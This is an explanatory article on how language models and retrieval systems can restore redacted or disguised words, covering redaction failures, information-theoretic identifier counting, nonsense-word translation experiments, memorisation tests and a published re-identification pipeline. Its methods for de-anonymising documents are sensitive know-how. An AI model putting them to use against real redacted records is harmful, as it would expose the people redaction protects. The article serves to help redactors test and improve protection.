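# How language models recover redacted and disguised words

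## What redaction removes and what it leaves behind

Redaction is the removal of chosen words from a text before other people see it. Government agencies redact the records they release, and researchers redact interviews before they share them. Anyone who does this assumes that a reader who cannot see a word cannot supply it either, and for many words that assumption is wrong. Here is a sentence with one word blacked out:

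> She closed her eyes and blew out the ███████ on her birthday cake.

Nearly every English speaker will read "candles", because "blew out", "birthday" and "cake" are still visible and all carry information about the missing word. Blacking it out therefore hid almost nothing. In "The code for her bicycle lock is ████", a reader can tell only that a number belongs there, probably one of four digits, so the redaction completely hides the code from anyone with no other way to find it.

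Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fill gaps like the one in the birthday-cake example very well, and they draw on far more knowledge than any single reader has. They have about as little chance as anyone else of recovering the lock code, unless someone has written it down somewhere the model can access.

### Masks, substitutes and identifiers

"Redact" used to mean something closer to "edit". It comes from the Latin *redigere*, to drive or send back. The sense of concealment appeared only around the middle of the twentieth century, according to *‘Redact’ resurfaces with the Epstein files* (Kaur, 2025). One early example is a 1957 New York appellate opinion about keeping parts of a defendant's confession out of evidence. Federal agencies then had many pages to black out because of photocopiers and the US Freedom of Information Act of 1966.

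Masking is redaction that leaves a visible placeholder, such as a black bar. Substitution replaces the word with another word, a code word or a nonsense string. Unlike a bar, a substitute can hide the fact that a word is missing, but the neighbouring words still fit the original better. In "blew out the pineapples on her birthday cake", for example, a reader can soon tell that "pineapples" replaced "candles".

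When the aim is to protect a person, each detail matters to the extent that it reveals who that person is. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022), an annotated collection of 1,268 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, uses the field's standard division between direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers. A direct identifier, such as a full name, mobile number, email address or medical record number, singles out a person by itself. A quasi-identifier, such as gender, employer, home town or date of birth, can do so only in combination with others. The boundary is slightly blurred. *Man vs the machine* (2023) counts names as direct identifiers but points out that they are not unique.

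Direct identifiers are fairly easy to list and find, but quasi-identifiers have no complete list. Pilán and colleagues give the number of a person's criminal convictions and the places they have visited as examples. The usual redaction tool is named-entity recognition (NER), software that finds names, places, dates and organisations in text. A redactor who relies on it will miss descriptions of someone's appearance or political opinions, and will also mask every date, including those that would not help identify anyone. A text with all its names removed may still fall well short of what European law counts as anonymous.

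### Three ways a redaction fails

The crudest redaction failure leaves the text in the file. In a PDF, a black rectangle can cover words that a reader can still recover by copying and pasting. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, found that two of 11 popular PDF redaction tools worked this way, and they found more than 6,000 such redactions in public documents. Reports of these failures are sometimes misleading. Wyatt (2025), in *A case study in PDF forensics*, written for the PDF Association, an industry body, examined a sample of the PDFs on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that the US Justice Department released on 19 December 2025, and found that the redactions were sound. News outlets and social media accounts had reported that readers could copy text from under the bars, but the recoverable text in the reports he checked came from older Justice Department documents.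 A redactor can also miss a mention. In a transcript from the Epstein files that DW's *Epstein files* (2026) describes, the department had redacted a survivor's name everywhere except on the last page, where a lawyer thanks her by name.

Sometimes the text is gone, but the layout still narrows down what it could have been. Courier, the typewriter-style font common in official papers, gives every character the same width, so a reader can count the missing characters by comparing the redaction bar with the lines above and below. In fonts with varying widths, the exact positions of the remaining characters also give information about the missing text.

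Better software can fix most of this by deleting the underlying text and making every bar the same length. Neither fix protects the missing word in the birthday cake example, because the meaning of the remaining words leaves very few plausible completions. This is the leak that language models exploit, and a redactor can reduce it only by removing more of the text or making it vaguer. A reader can also combine leaks. If the bar over "candles" is exactly seven characters long, the reader can rule out the few alternatives, such as "sparkler".

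### From guessing letters to predicting words

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon measured how much of an unfamiliar text a reader can supply unaided. He asked a subject to guess a passage one character at a time, choosing from the 26 letters and the space. After each guess, he confirmed it if it was right or gave the correct character if it was wrong. The subject guessed 89 of the 129 characters correctly, or 69%, while random guessing would have got about five. Most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where several continuations were still possible.

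Shannon then copied out the passage with a dash in place of every letter the subject had guessed correctly. The result looks like a heavily redacted document, but he argued that it contains the same information as the original, because an exact twin of the subject would make the same guesses and could turn every dash back into its letter.

Shannon measured this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and choosing among *n* equally likely options takes log₂ *n* bits. If English were a random string of 27 symbols, each would carry about 4.75 bits. Shannon estimated that once a reader can use the preceding hundred letters or so, each letter carries only around one bit, which makes ordinary English roughly 75% redundant. He also tried the game backwards, with the subject guessing the letter *before* a known stretch of text.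 This felt much harder, but the subject did almost as well, with 66 correct first guesses out of 101, compared with 70 going forwards. This matters for redaction because a black bar usually has text on both sides.

Redaction differs from Shannon's experiment in two ways. Shannon's dashes replaced only the letters his subject guessed correctly, whereas a redactor removes words because they are sensitive, and those can be as guessable as "candles" or as arbitrary as a lock code. Shannon's subject also learned after every guess whether it was correct, which someone guessing a redacted word does not.

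Developers train language models on what is essentially Shannon's game. They cut an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. For a large model, it repeats this over trillions of tokens. Some models instead train on infilling, which means predicting the missing middle of a passage from the text on both sides. Recovering the words on a redacted page is close to these training tasks, except that the correct words aren't available for comparison.

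The error in this training is again measured in bits. If a model gives the true word a probability *p*, then learning the word supplies −log₂ *p* bits. If the true word is "candles" and the model gives it a probability of 0.98, the black bar hides about 0.03 bits. A random four-digit code has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so its bar hides 13.3 bits. Training a better model can reduce the first number further but not the second, because patterns in the language don't help predict a random code.

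To predict words well, a model has to learn about the world as well as about grammar. It can complete "The first person to walk on the Moon was ████" only because its training text mentioned Neil Armstrong many times. Knowledge that a model has learned this way and can use without looking anything up is called parametric knowledge. It can include personal details. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) describes models leaking identifiers from their training text by predicting or regurgitating them. That text contained 8,832 distinct direct identifiers and 15,263 indirect ones. Protecting only the indirect identifiers improved privacy considerably more than protecting only the direct ones, which helped slightly.

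In retrieval, software fetches documents or web pages, and the model reads them before it answers. Even if a model's training data didn't include a local news story about a baker who sued a landlord, the model can find the story with a search tool and read the baker's name there. Parametric knowledge and retrieval both add to an attacker's background knowledge, which is everything the attacker knows or can consult beyond the redacted text. Retrieval is harder to guard against, because a model's parametric knowledge stops growing when its training ends, while the searchable web keeps growing. A redaction that holds today can fail next year because of something published in between.

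### How many bits pick out one person

The same arithmetic applies to people. In a primer for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Peter Eckersley treats identifying someone as a matter of supplying missing information. There are about 8 billion people, and log₂ of 8 billion is just under 33, so it takes about 33 bits to pick out one of them. A fact true of a fraction *p* of the population supplies −log₂ *p* bits, so a trait shared by one person in a thousand supplies about 10. Three such traits, if they are independent, supply about 30 bits and narrow 8 billion people to about eight.

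The bits from two traits can be added only if the traits are unrelated. Suppose that one person in a thousand is a midwife, one in a thousand works on a maternity ward, and half of all midwives work on one. The job supplies 10 bits. Once a reader knows the job, the ward supplies only one more, because it rules out only half of the midwives. The total is 11 bits, which leaves 4 million people. Treating the traits as independent would give 20 bits and leave 8,000 people, which is too few by a factor of 500. In Eckersley's example, which is the extreme case, a star sign supplies 3.58 bits on its own but none to someone who already knows the birthday.

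The same type of detail can also reveal much more about one person's identity than another's. By EFF's figures for 2007, knowing that someone lived in ZIP code 90210, in Beverly Hills, provided 18.2 bits of identifying information, while knowing that they lived in 40203, a part of Louisville with 452 residents, provided 23.8. A rule that leaves town names in therefore protects people in large towns much better than people in small ones.

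*33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011), from the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, accepts the mathematics behind this counting but fairly objects that being unique is different from being named. A set of facts may fit exactly one person on Earth, but re-identification (linking a text stripped of identifiers to the person it concerns) still requires another source that connects those facts to a name.

For *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Many US states were then collecting hospital records that omitted names but often included ZIP code, birth date and sex, so anyone with both files could match them and attach names to diagnoses. Using 1990 census data, Sweeney found that the combination of these three details was likely to be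 unique for 87% of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people.

That figure became famous but is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise and got 63% for the 2000 census and 61% for 1990. He could not fully explain the gap because he lacked details of Sweeney's method, though he suspected that the 1990 data gave ages too coarsely at ZIP-code level. Counting bits suggests why the three details should identify most people but not everyone. *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* puts the three together at 29.7 bits, slightly more than the 28 to 29 needed to single out one American. People are not spread evenly over ZIP codes and ages, so many will share all three details with somebody else.

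Golle's other result is more encouraging for redactors. If the full birth date is replaced with just the year, the three details single out 0.2% of Americans instead of 63%, and the typical person under 50 shares them with about 200 others. Removing the day and month takes away about 8.5 bits of information, which is enough here to keep nearly everyone from being singled out.

A redactor can check a table of hospital records column by column, but an interview has no columns, and identifying details can appear anywhere in it. For example, a redactor might shorten the speaker's date of birth to a year but leave in a remark two pages later about turning eighteen on the day of a general election, which reveals the full date.

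## How a model works out a missing word from its context

To get from a remark about turning eighteen on election day to a date of birth, a reader has to see that the remark is about a birthday and then work out which dates fit. Language models fill most gaps in roughly the same way. The visible words suggest a topic, and the topic makes some missing words much likelier than others. As a formula:

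> P(word | context) = Σ P(word | topic, context) × P(topic | context)

P means "the probability of" and the vertical bar means "given". The context is all the text that is still visible. A topic can be a subject such as tennis, a situation such as a divorce, or a type of document such as a police report.

- P(word | context) is the probability that a particular word fills the gap.
- P(topic | context) is the probability that the text has a particular topic, judging by the visible words.
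- P(word | topic, context) is the probability of the word if that really is the topic, again taking the visible words into account.
- Σ is an instruction to add up the products for all the possible topics.

Suppose a redactor masks one word in "She packed her ████ and drove to the match". (The figures in this example are invented.) From this sentence alone, the match has a 0.4 probability of being tennis and a 0.3 probability each of being hockey or football. The missing word has a 0.5 chance of being "racket" if the match is tennis and practically none if it is hockey or football, so the probability of "racket" is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the next sentence is "She won in straight sets", the probability of tennis rises to 0.98 and that of "racket" to 0.49.

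Suppose the redactor has also masked the name of her opponent. Knowing the sport helps much less here. If she was equally likely to have faced any of 1,000 players, each name has a probability of about 0.001, so the bar over the name hides about ten bits, compared with about one bit for "racket".

The formula is a rule of probability that holds for any list of topics covering every case without overlaps, but it doesn't show whether language models do anything like this calculation. Xie, Liang and colleagues argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that they do, using a version of the formula with "concept" in place of "topic". In one of their examples, GPT-3 receives the statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by "Marie Curie was". It gives "Polish" the highest probability, although "a physicist" would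 be just as grammatical. The concept is a pattern from short biographies, in which a nationality follows a name. Xie and colleagues proved that a perfect next-word predictor would pick up such concepts under certain conditions, but only for artificial text in which a single hidden concept generates each document.

Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, trained a simple classifier to read a document's mix of topics from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and the most likely words in their sports topic include "team", "game" and "league". On artificial documents with five possible topics, the classifier found the main one 83% of the time in the easiest setting, close to the 87% that a conventional topic model achieved. They also found topic information in three models trained on real text. These results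 show that the models contain this information, but not that they use it to fill gaps. The version of the formula in this work also assumes that word order doesn't matter once the topic is known, which is only roughly true. Grammar matters too, and the gap in "blew out the ████" needs a noun whatever the topic is.

### A football story in nonsense words

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) gave models much less to work with than a redacted page usually does. They replaced most of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in a text with random nonsense words, but kept the small grammatical words, punctuation, capital letters, numbers and endings such as "-ed" and "-s". They then asked a model to translate the "Jabberwockified" text, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, into ordinary English.

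One of the texts was an American football story that ESPN had posted that same day, so the model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not have seen it in training. With nonsense words substituted, the description of a player's season read "he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs with the Phlal". Gemini translated this as "he had 88 receptions for 884 yards with the Eagles". The translation was correct except for the team, which should have been the Dolphins.

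The formula explains both the success and the mistake. American sportswriters sum up a season of catching passes as "88 of something for 884 of something", so the probability that the story is about football is close to 1. In a football story, "receptions" and "yards" are almost the only words that fit. "The Phlal" is clearly a team, but the National Football League has 32 teams. If all are equally likely, the right one has a probability of 1 in 32, which leaves five bits of information hidden.

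The rest of the translation was more mixed:

| ESPN's story | Gemini's translation |
|---|---|
| a career year | a great season |
| a one-year extension for $12 million | a one-year deal for $12 million |
| the Steelers | the Giants |
| Smith | "[Name]" |
| underpaid on his old contract | put on waivers |
| seven years of relative mediocrity | earlier seasons of steady growth |

The clearest failures are the names, which are arbitrary: the story would have read just as naturally with others. General content was easier to recover, but not reliably so. "Mediocrity" and "steady growth" are nearly opposite verdicts, and a sportswriter might give either on a player's early career. Knowing the topic narrowed the options to things people say about footballers, but didn't show which of them this writer had said.

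The numbers are still visible, though, and they are a quasi-identifier. A person with a table of season statistics, or a model with a search tool, could look up who caught 88 passes for 884 yards and identify both the player and the team.

In another example, restoring a single word changed the topic of the model's translation. A Reddit user had bought *ontbijtspek*, a Dutch breakfast bacon, and wanted to know whether people in the Netherlands ate it raw. OpenAI's o3 model translated the nonsense version as a question about whether the flavouring MSG is safe to eat in the United States. It kept the outline of the story, in which two people buy an unfamiliar food, try some at home, read the label and then find conflicting advice. When Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas restored only the word "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about a Dutch smoked beef, which the shopper had found next to the other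 sandwich meats. It also recovered the languages the shopper had searched in, English and Dutch, which it had previously translated as "Google" and "Wikipedia". A redactor who overlooks one place name may therefore help a model recover many other details.

A third text explained that US federal law overrides state law, using a Massachusetts law on hearing-aid labels as an example. Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the legal principle almost perfectly but made the example about cigarettes and didn't name a state. The passage came from the supplementary materials of a published paper, so it may have been in the models' training data. But no model recovered the hearing-aid example, which Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas reasonably take as a sign that the models were rebuilding the passage instead of reproducing it from memory.

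They also replaced every content word in this passage with "BLANK", which is close to an ordinary blacked-out page. Gemini 3 Pro still recovered the principle. It again wrongly chose cigarettes as the product, but this time it correctly named Massachusetts. The wrong product may have led it to the right state, since in 2001 the US Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts restrictions on cigarette advertising, ruling that federal law overrode them.

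### How well it works on average

To measure how often this works beyond a few striking examples, Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, tested 150 passages averaging 557 tokens, 50 each from podcasts, screenplays and fiction. Within a passage, the same nonsense word always stood for the same original word. They told OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to translate as specifically as it could and not to fall back on words like "something".

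They scored each translation by comparing its embedding with that of the original. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts have a similarity of 1. The translations' similarity to the originals averaged 0.59 and ranged from 0.34 to 0.99.

A vague translation might score fairly well simply because it sounds like a podcast or a novel, so Lupyan and Yang also compared each translation with a randomly chosen original from the same genre. This baseline averaged 0.43. The translations scored 0.59 against their own originals, so they clearly resembled those more than other texts, but that is only a little over a quarter of the way from the baseline to a perfect score. The average translation was much worse than the showpiece examples, although stronger models have come out since and would probably do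 better.

They then degraded the passages in five other ways. Four made the translations significantly worse: removing auxiliary verbs such as "can" and "must", removing prepositions as well, taking out capitals and numerals, and stripping most of the punctuation. The fifth replaced every content word with "BLANK". This removed a clue, since a repeated nonsense word at least shows that the same thing has come up again. The average score was still statistically indistinguishable from the one for nonsense words, but the scores varied more. Some passages became completely unrecoverable, and others came out much better than before.

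This suggests that, on average, identical black bars don't hide the gist of a text any better than consistent code words do. The experiment didn't measure whether the bars are better at hiding a person's identity. Consistent code words could plausibly make a person easier to identify, because they let a reader collect everything the text reveals about "Person A".

A redactor would never think of masking the words that survived in every version. Passages with a higher proportion of these words were easier to recover. Lupyan and Yang call the pattern they form a semantic fingerprint. They also asked GPT-5.1 to translate each nonsense word separately. The ten words it recovered best were "thank", "matter", "think", "know", "talk", "guess", "want", "tell", "speak" and "able". The strongest predictor of success was how common the original word is in English, and words that occurred several times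 in a passage were also easier. Nouns, foreign words and conjunctions were among the hardest types of word. This helps redactors a little, since names, places and employers are all nouns and many of them are rare.

More context generally helped. "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean almost anything by itself. Within a nonsense-filled paragraph from an unpublished story, a model read it as "He dragged a spare chair"; the original was "He dragged a second chair". Context also determined how models filled the gap in "my BLANK and I", where the missing word is "wife". In the original passage, models consistently chose "partner" or "spouse" and never "friend" or "husband". When Lupyan and Yang moved the phrase into a nonsense passage about training a dog, "dog" appeared among the answers.

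People can do a little of this too. In an earlier experiment that Lupyan and Yang describe, adults were exposed once to a children's story of about 600 words in which nonsense had replaced ordinary words. Asked what "stronk" (originally "cricket") meant, 38% correctly chose "an insect" from a list, compared with none of the people who had not been exposed to the story.

### What the score can't show and what nobody knows

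A single similarity score combines gist and detail, which matter separately for redaction. Lupyan and Yang found the score reliable below 0.3 and above 0.7. In between, a translation that gets the gist but misses many details can score the same as one that gets some details right but the gist wrong. The overall mean of 0.59 falls in this range. The score also doesn't measure how often a name, date or address was recovered, which anyone protecting a witness would want to know.

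In one of their own examples, the original sentence describes an old mare grazing in a sunny hillside pasture. From that sentence alone, the model described a woman pacing around a small room, which scored 0.37. With 225 content words of context, it described a young person playing by a path, and the score rose to 0.64. The second version is better because the scene is outdoors, but no reader would know from it that the original was about a horse.

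How the models do this is also unknown. They might first identify the genre and topic and then use them to choose the words, as the formula suggests. They might instead start from small patterns such as "88 … for 884 …" and build up to the topic. Lupyan and Yang say they can't tell which, and a model could also do both at once. The formula describes what a good guess should take into account, whatever steps the model takes.

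Only reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, did the task well. Gemini 3 Pro did best, followed by GPT-5.1. Models with further training to follow instructions did it badly, and base models, which developers have trained only to predict text, couldn't do it at all. The base models' failure is a little surprising, because predicting text is all they do. They may be bad at responding to a request for a translation. Reasoning models may do better because they can try out a reading of one sentence, check it against the others and revise it, which would help with a text that has hundreds of gaps. Both explanations are guesses, because Lupyan and Yang give the comparison only in brief.

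### Remembering the text instead of working it out

The best translation scored 0.99. From "My skelt's swoaf frurg being Strizz, and my Whulge frurg Phelve", the model produced "My father's family name being Pirrip, and my Christian name Philip", which is the opening of *Great Expectations*. Nobody could work out "Pirrip" just from knowing that the sentence is about a family. The model had learned Dickens's text in training and recognised it from the arrangement of small words, capitals and punctuation. In the formula, the "topic" was this particular book. Once a model has identified the passage, every missing word in it has a probability close to 1, however arbitrary the word is.

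A model can also recall text instead of reconstructing it from context, sometimes at great length. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that a short snippet from the opening of the first Harry Potter book was enough for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to generate a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. The first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* likewise led it to generate hundreds of pages of Orwell's text.

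To test whether models can recover words from text they have not seen, as they would have to with redacted unpublished documents, Lupyan and Yang compared nine pairs of passages on the same topics. One passage in each pair came from a source known to be in OpenAI's training data, such as Wikipedia, and the other from an unpublished student essay. The model averaged 0.69 on the familiar passages and 0.61 on the new ones, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Nine pairs are too few to rule out an advantage for familiar text, but the model clearly did well on the new passages too. It also scored higher on many new passages than on fiction and screenplays that it had certainly seen.

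In the most impressive of the new passages, the model apparently relied on prior knowledge as well as context. A student essay contained the sentence "we are introduced to Chow Mo-wan, who moves into an apartment downtown". With the name disguised as "Wourge Phrear-gwurr", the model still translated the sentence as being about a man called Chow. The passage scored 0.92, while a Wikipedia excerpt on the same topic scored 0.54. The model had never seen the essay, but Chow Mo-wan is the hero of *In the Mood for Love*, a film that critics have written about at length. A hyphenated name and a move into an apartment with a wife were apparently enough to identify the film. When a new text has a famous subject, a model can use what it learned in training to supply names that it could not work out from the context alone. Models that recognise masked companies in financial news can do the same.

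### Telling the two apart

It is hard to work out which route a model took. An early attempt was the name-cloze test, which *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) used to find out which novels OpenAI's models had memorised. The researchers took passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one character's name and no other names of any kind, masked the name, and asked the model to supply it. In one passage, a man and his family go out to plant yams after heavy rain. GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo", the hero of Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*.

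The test assumes that a name is nearly impossible to guess from so little context. One of the researchers tried it without looking anything up and got none right. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the collection, would have been right 0.6% of the time. GPT-4 named the character in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% of those from the first Harry Potter book. Such books were exceptions among the 571 tested. GPT-4's accuracy was 24% for novels published before 1923, about the same for science fiction and fantasy, and about 2% to 5% for every other category.

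The memorised books were largely those whose text appears most often online. For books published before 1928, GPT-4's accuracy correlated with the number of Google results for phrases from the book at 0.74, compared with 0.37 for later books. When GPT-4 got a name wrong, it was more likely to give one from a book it had memorised than from one it hadn't. A confident, specific answer may therefore come from a different text.

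Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, repeated the test on 20 novels and made sure no single character dominated, since a model can do well on *Alice* by answering "Alice" every time. GPT-4o supplied 38.6% of the names in English passages, and the models they tested scored close to zero on books published in 2024. Recognising the book was much easier, and GPT-4o gave the correct title and author for 92.3% of the English passages. The gap makes sense because knowing the book doesn't settle which of its many characters is speaking. GPT-4o also got 6.3% of the names in new machine translations into languages such as Yoruba and Tahitian, in which none of these books had appeared. It can't have memorised those sentences, so it must remember more than the exact wording.

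Masking the character's name also made the book harder to recognise. On average, the models correctly identified the book from 63.8% of the English passages when the name was included and 33.6% when it was masked.

Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, tested memorisation by masking any word with a high surprisal, not just names. Surprisal is the amount of information, in bits, that hiding a word removes. They used BERT, a small and much older model, to find these words, such as "hexagon" in the insult "you're basically a hexagon", and asked GPT-4 to fill them in. If GPT-4 got at least two right in a passage, they counted the passage as memorised. When the masked words were character names, 82% of the passages they flagged came from books that GPT-4 had probably seen, compared with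 57% for the common method of asking a model to continue a passage.

The weak point is the assumption that a word too hard for BERT to work out is also too hard for GPT-4. As models get better at reconstruction, a correct answer becomes weaker evidence of memory. In *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026) found that models could often fill in masked names even in scientific papers published after their training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly filled in 64.3% of the names in papers from 2020, which they assumed it had seen, and 60.4% of those in papers published after its training ended. GPT-4o got 61.2% and 50.0%. With only about 100 papers in each group, even that larger gap could be due to chance. On Wikipedia, GPT-4o scored 80.3% on both seen and "unseen" passages, but the "unseen" ones were newer versions of articles it had probably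 read.

These passages were easier than those of Chang and colleagues because they were longer and often contained other names. This makes them more like real documents. It also lets a model often supply the missing name without having seen the text before. Researchers who use the name-cloze test have to allow for such guesses. *ANIMASK* (2026), which used the test to check that models had not memorised a set of stories, traced some of the apparent signs of memorisation to names that are easy to guess.

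A model can reproduce text exactly without recalling it in the ordinary sense. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sorts word-for-word output into three kinds. A model can recite text that occurred many times in training, rebuild text that follows a template, such as a counting sequence, and recollect text it saw only a few times. Why models can recollect text after so few exposures is poorly understood.

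Whether a model remembered a redacted name or worked it out makes no difference to the person named, but it matters to a redactor judging which documents are at risk. Recall mainly threatens texts that are already widely copied, while reconstruction threatens any text that leaves enough context, including an unpublished interview. Masking every name in a passage can make reconstruction harder. When Janicki and colleagues did this instead of masking just one name, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the unseen papers fell from 60.4% to 36.2%, because each name had been a clue to the others. With every name masked, all six models also did better on the older papers than on the unseen ones, by 2 to 10 percentage points, which is the clearest sign of memory in the study.

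## Restoring masked passages with the help of other documents

When every name in a passage is masked, the remaining words may not be enough to restore any of them, but other documents can help, such as a press summary of a court ruling or a patient's earlier notes from the same clinic. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, built a system that searches such documents and uses what it finds to fill the gaps one by one. They intended it as a test for redactors, who could run it on a document before release to see which masked words it can restore.

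### Search, fill, repeat

The system first runs a coarse search, comparing the visible words of the redacted document with every document in a database and keeping the 100 closest matches. This works much like an ordinary keyword search and is fast enough for millions of documents.

The system then runs a finer search for each gap. It cuts the 100 documents into overlapping passages of about 600 characters and uses the text around the gap as a query to find the passages most likely to contain the missing words. Standard search models do this badly because they rely heavily on names, which redacted text lacks. Charpentier and Lison therefore trained their own model on masked Wikipedia biographies. The training counts any passage containing the missing words as a good result. If the missing word is Aachen, the German city where an applicant was born, a passage describing Aachen as Germany's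 westernmost city counts. This rule is crude, because if the missing word is the "four" in "four gold medals", a passage that mentions four of something else also counts.

A language model then reads the best passages along with the text around the gap, and writes a guess. The system inserts the guess into the document, picks another gap at random and searches again using the updated text, until no gaps are left. Charpentier and Lison tried two models for this step. The first was GLM, a small model with 335 million parameters, which they trained for the task and gave one or two passages at a time. The second was a general-purpose Mistral model with 12 billion parameters, which read ten passages at a time.

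### Four databases and three kinds of document

How much the system recovers depends mostly on what is in the database, so they tested four levels of background knowledge:

- **Level 1:** no database. The model has only the redacted document and its parametric knowledge.
- **Level 2:** general documents on related subjects, without the original of any redacted text.
- **Level 3:** the same, plus the originals of the other documents in the collection.
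- **Level 4:** everything, including the original of the document that the system is trying to restore.

At level 4, the system only has to find the original and copy from it.

The test used 298 Wikipedia biographies, 127 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and 298 clinical notes. In the biographies, the researchers masked everything that named entity recognition (NER) software identified. The level 2 database for the biographies was the 4.7 million Wikipedia articles that are not biographies. The rulings came from the Text Anonymization Benchmark, in which people had done the masking. The clinical notes described 85 invented patients. A simulator had produced the patients' records, and GPT-4 had turned them into notes. The level 2 database for the notes included those records.

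For the rulings, level 2 contained 28,569 summaries, reports and case notices from the court, and three articles about each test ruling, which Mistral's model had generated from the ruling's full text. These articles made level 2 less general than it sounds. They are a reasonable stand-in for close press coverage, which most court cases don't get.

The table shows exact match, the share of gaps for which the system restored precisely the original words:

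| Database | Biographies (GLM) | Rulings (GLM) | Rulings (Mistral) | Clinical notes (GLM) | Clinical notes (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. None | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 18.3% | 4.8% |
| 2. General documents | 7.6% | 11.3% | 10.6% | 18.9% | 4.5% |
| 3. All except the original | 9.6% | 14.3% | 11.0% | 42.3% | 19.9% |
| 4. All, with the original | 80.1% | 66.0% | 37.3% | 90.9% | 30.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, the method can recover as many as 80% of masked passages. That figure is for biographies at level 4, with the unredacted biography in the database. Without the original, the system recovered under 10% when it could search two million other biographies and the rest of Wikipedia, and about 6% when it had nothing to search.

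The 10% is partly due to the limits of this search. At level 3, the 100 retrieved documents contained the missing words for 60% of the gaps in the biographies, but the top-ranked passage contained them for only 14% of those gaps. Some of the 60% will be coincidences, like the wrong "four", but a better search could probably recover more.

Exact match is also strict. In one ruling, Mistral's model named the Polish government's representative as "J. Wołąsiewicz", which counts as wrong because the original has "Mr" in front. A more lenient measure, token recall, gives credit for the part of a guess that overlaps with the original. On this measure, Mistral's model scored 47% instead of 11% on the rulings at level 2. But token recall also gives partial credit for a date with the right month and the wrong year, so it overstates what an attacker would learn.

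### Which details come back

In the biographies, the system did best on the most predictable words. Without any database, it restored 51% of ordinals such as "first" and "second", 28% of other plain numbers and 18% of nationalities and religious or political groups. It restored 4% of dates and under 1% of people's names. With a database of everything except the original, it still restored only 2.5% of names.

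The Text Anonymization Benchmark labels each masked detail in the rulings as a direct identifier or a quasi-identifier. Twelve law students at the University of Oslo labelled the details for Pilán and colleagues, spending an average of 22 minutes on each ruling. They classed 4.4% of the personal details they found as direct identifiers and 63% as quasi-identifiers, and left the rest visible. In a case about a dismissed microbiologist, for example, they masked the applicant's name, birth year, profession, employer, laboratory and city, but not the word "Director".

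The students did not always agree on what to mask. Since several sets of masks can protect the same person, Pilán and colleagues kept all the students' versions instead of merging them into one correct answer. They also proposed counting a detail as protected only if every mention of it is masked.

With no database, GLM restored none of the direct identifiers in the rulings and 0.9% of the quasi-identifiers. At level 3, it restored 0.8% of the direct identifiers and 15.4% of the quasi-identifiers. Even with the original available, it restored only 28.6% and 68.9%, respectively. The lower rates for direct identifiers are roughly what one would expect, since names and case numbers are arbitrary.

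In Charpentier and Lison's experiments, neither model restored more than about 12% of quasi-identifiers exactly at level 2, and even token recall stayed below 50%. These results don't support their conclusion that most quasi-identifiers can be restored even with modest background knowledge.

### Filling the gaps without finding the person

Charpentier and Lison separately tested whether a model could identify the person a filled-in ruling was about. They gave another small model the ruling and a list of the 127 applicants, and had it rank the names. A random guess would put the right applicant first 0.8% of the time.

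The ranking model put the right applicant first for 5.5% of the rulings (seven of them) when every gap was still masked. After GLM filled the gaps, the figure was 7.1% with the level 2 database and 4.7% with level 3. It rose sharply, to 37%, only when the database contained the originals. The restored dates and places seem to have been almost useless for identifying applicants, probably because the ranking model received only their names and no facts about them. An agent that searches the live web, as in *AgentDoxx* (2026), could look for such facts.

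The results for the clinical notes look more alarming. The model picked the right patient out of 85 for 46% of the notes before the system filled any gaps, and for 63% after GLM filled them at level 3. Charpentier and Lison warn that generated notes may contain artificial clues to the patient's identity. That seems likely, since the model could already match nearly half of the masked notes to the right patient.

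### How one guess affects the next

Each guess becomes part of the text that the system uses for its next search, so both good and bad guesses can spread. Consider an invented sentence with three gaps:

> She welded hulls at the ████ in ████ until it closed in ████.

The missing words are "shipyard", "Eastport" and "1987". The database contains two relevant news stories, one about a shipyard in Eastport that closed in 1987 and one about a steelworks in Millbrook that closed in 1992.

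If the system works from left to right, "hulls" makes "shipyard" an easy first guess. A search for the town then brings up the Eastport story, which also supplies the year. If the system works from right to left, it has to start with the year, and both stories fit. If it wrongly picks 1992, the next search includes "1992" and brings up the Millbrook story, so the system fills in "Millbrook" and then "steelworks", even though hulls aren't welded at a steelworks.

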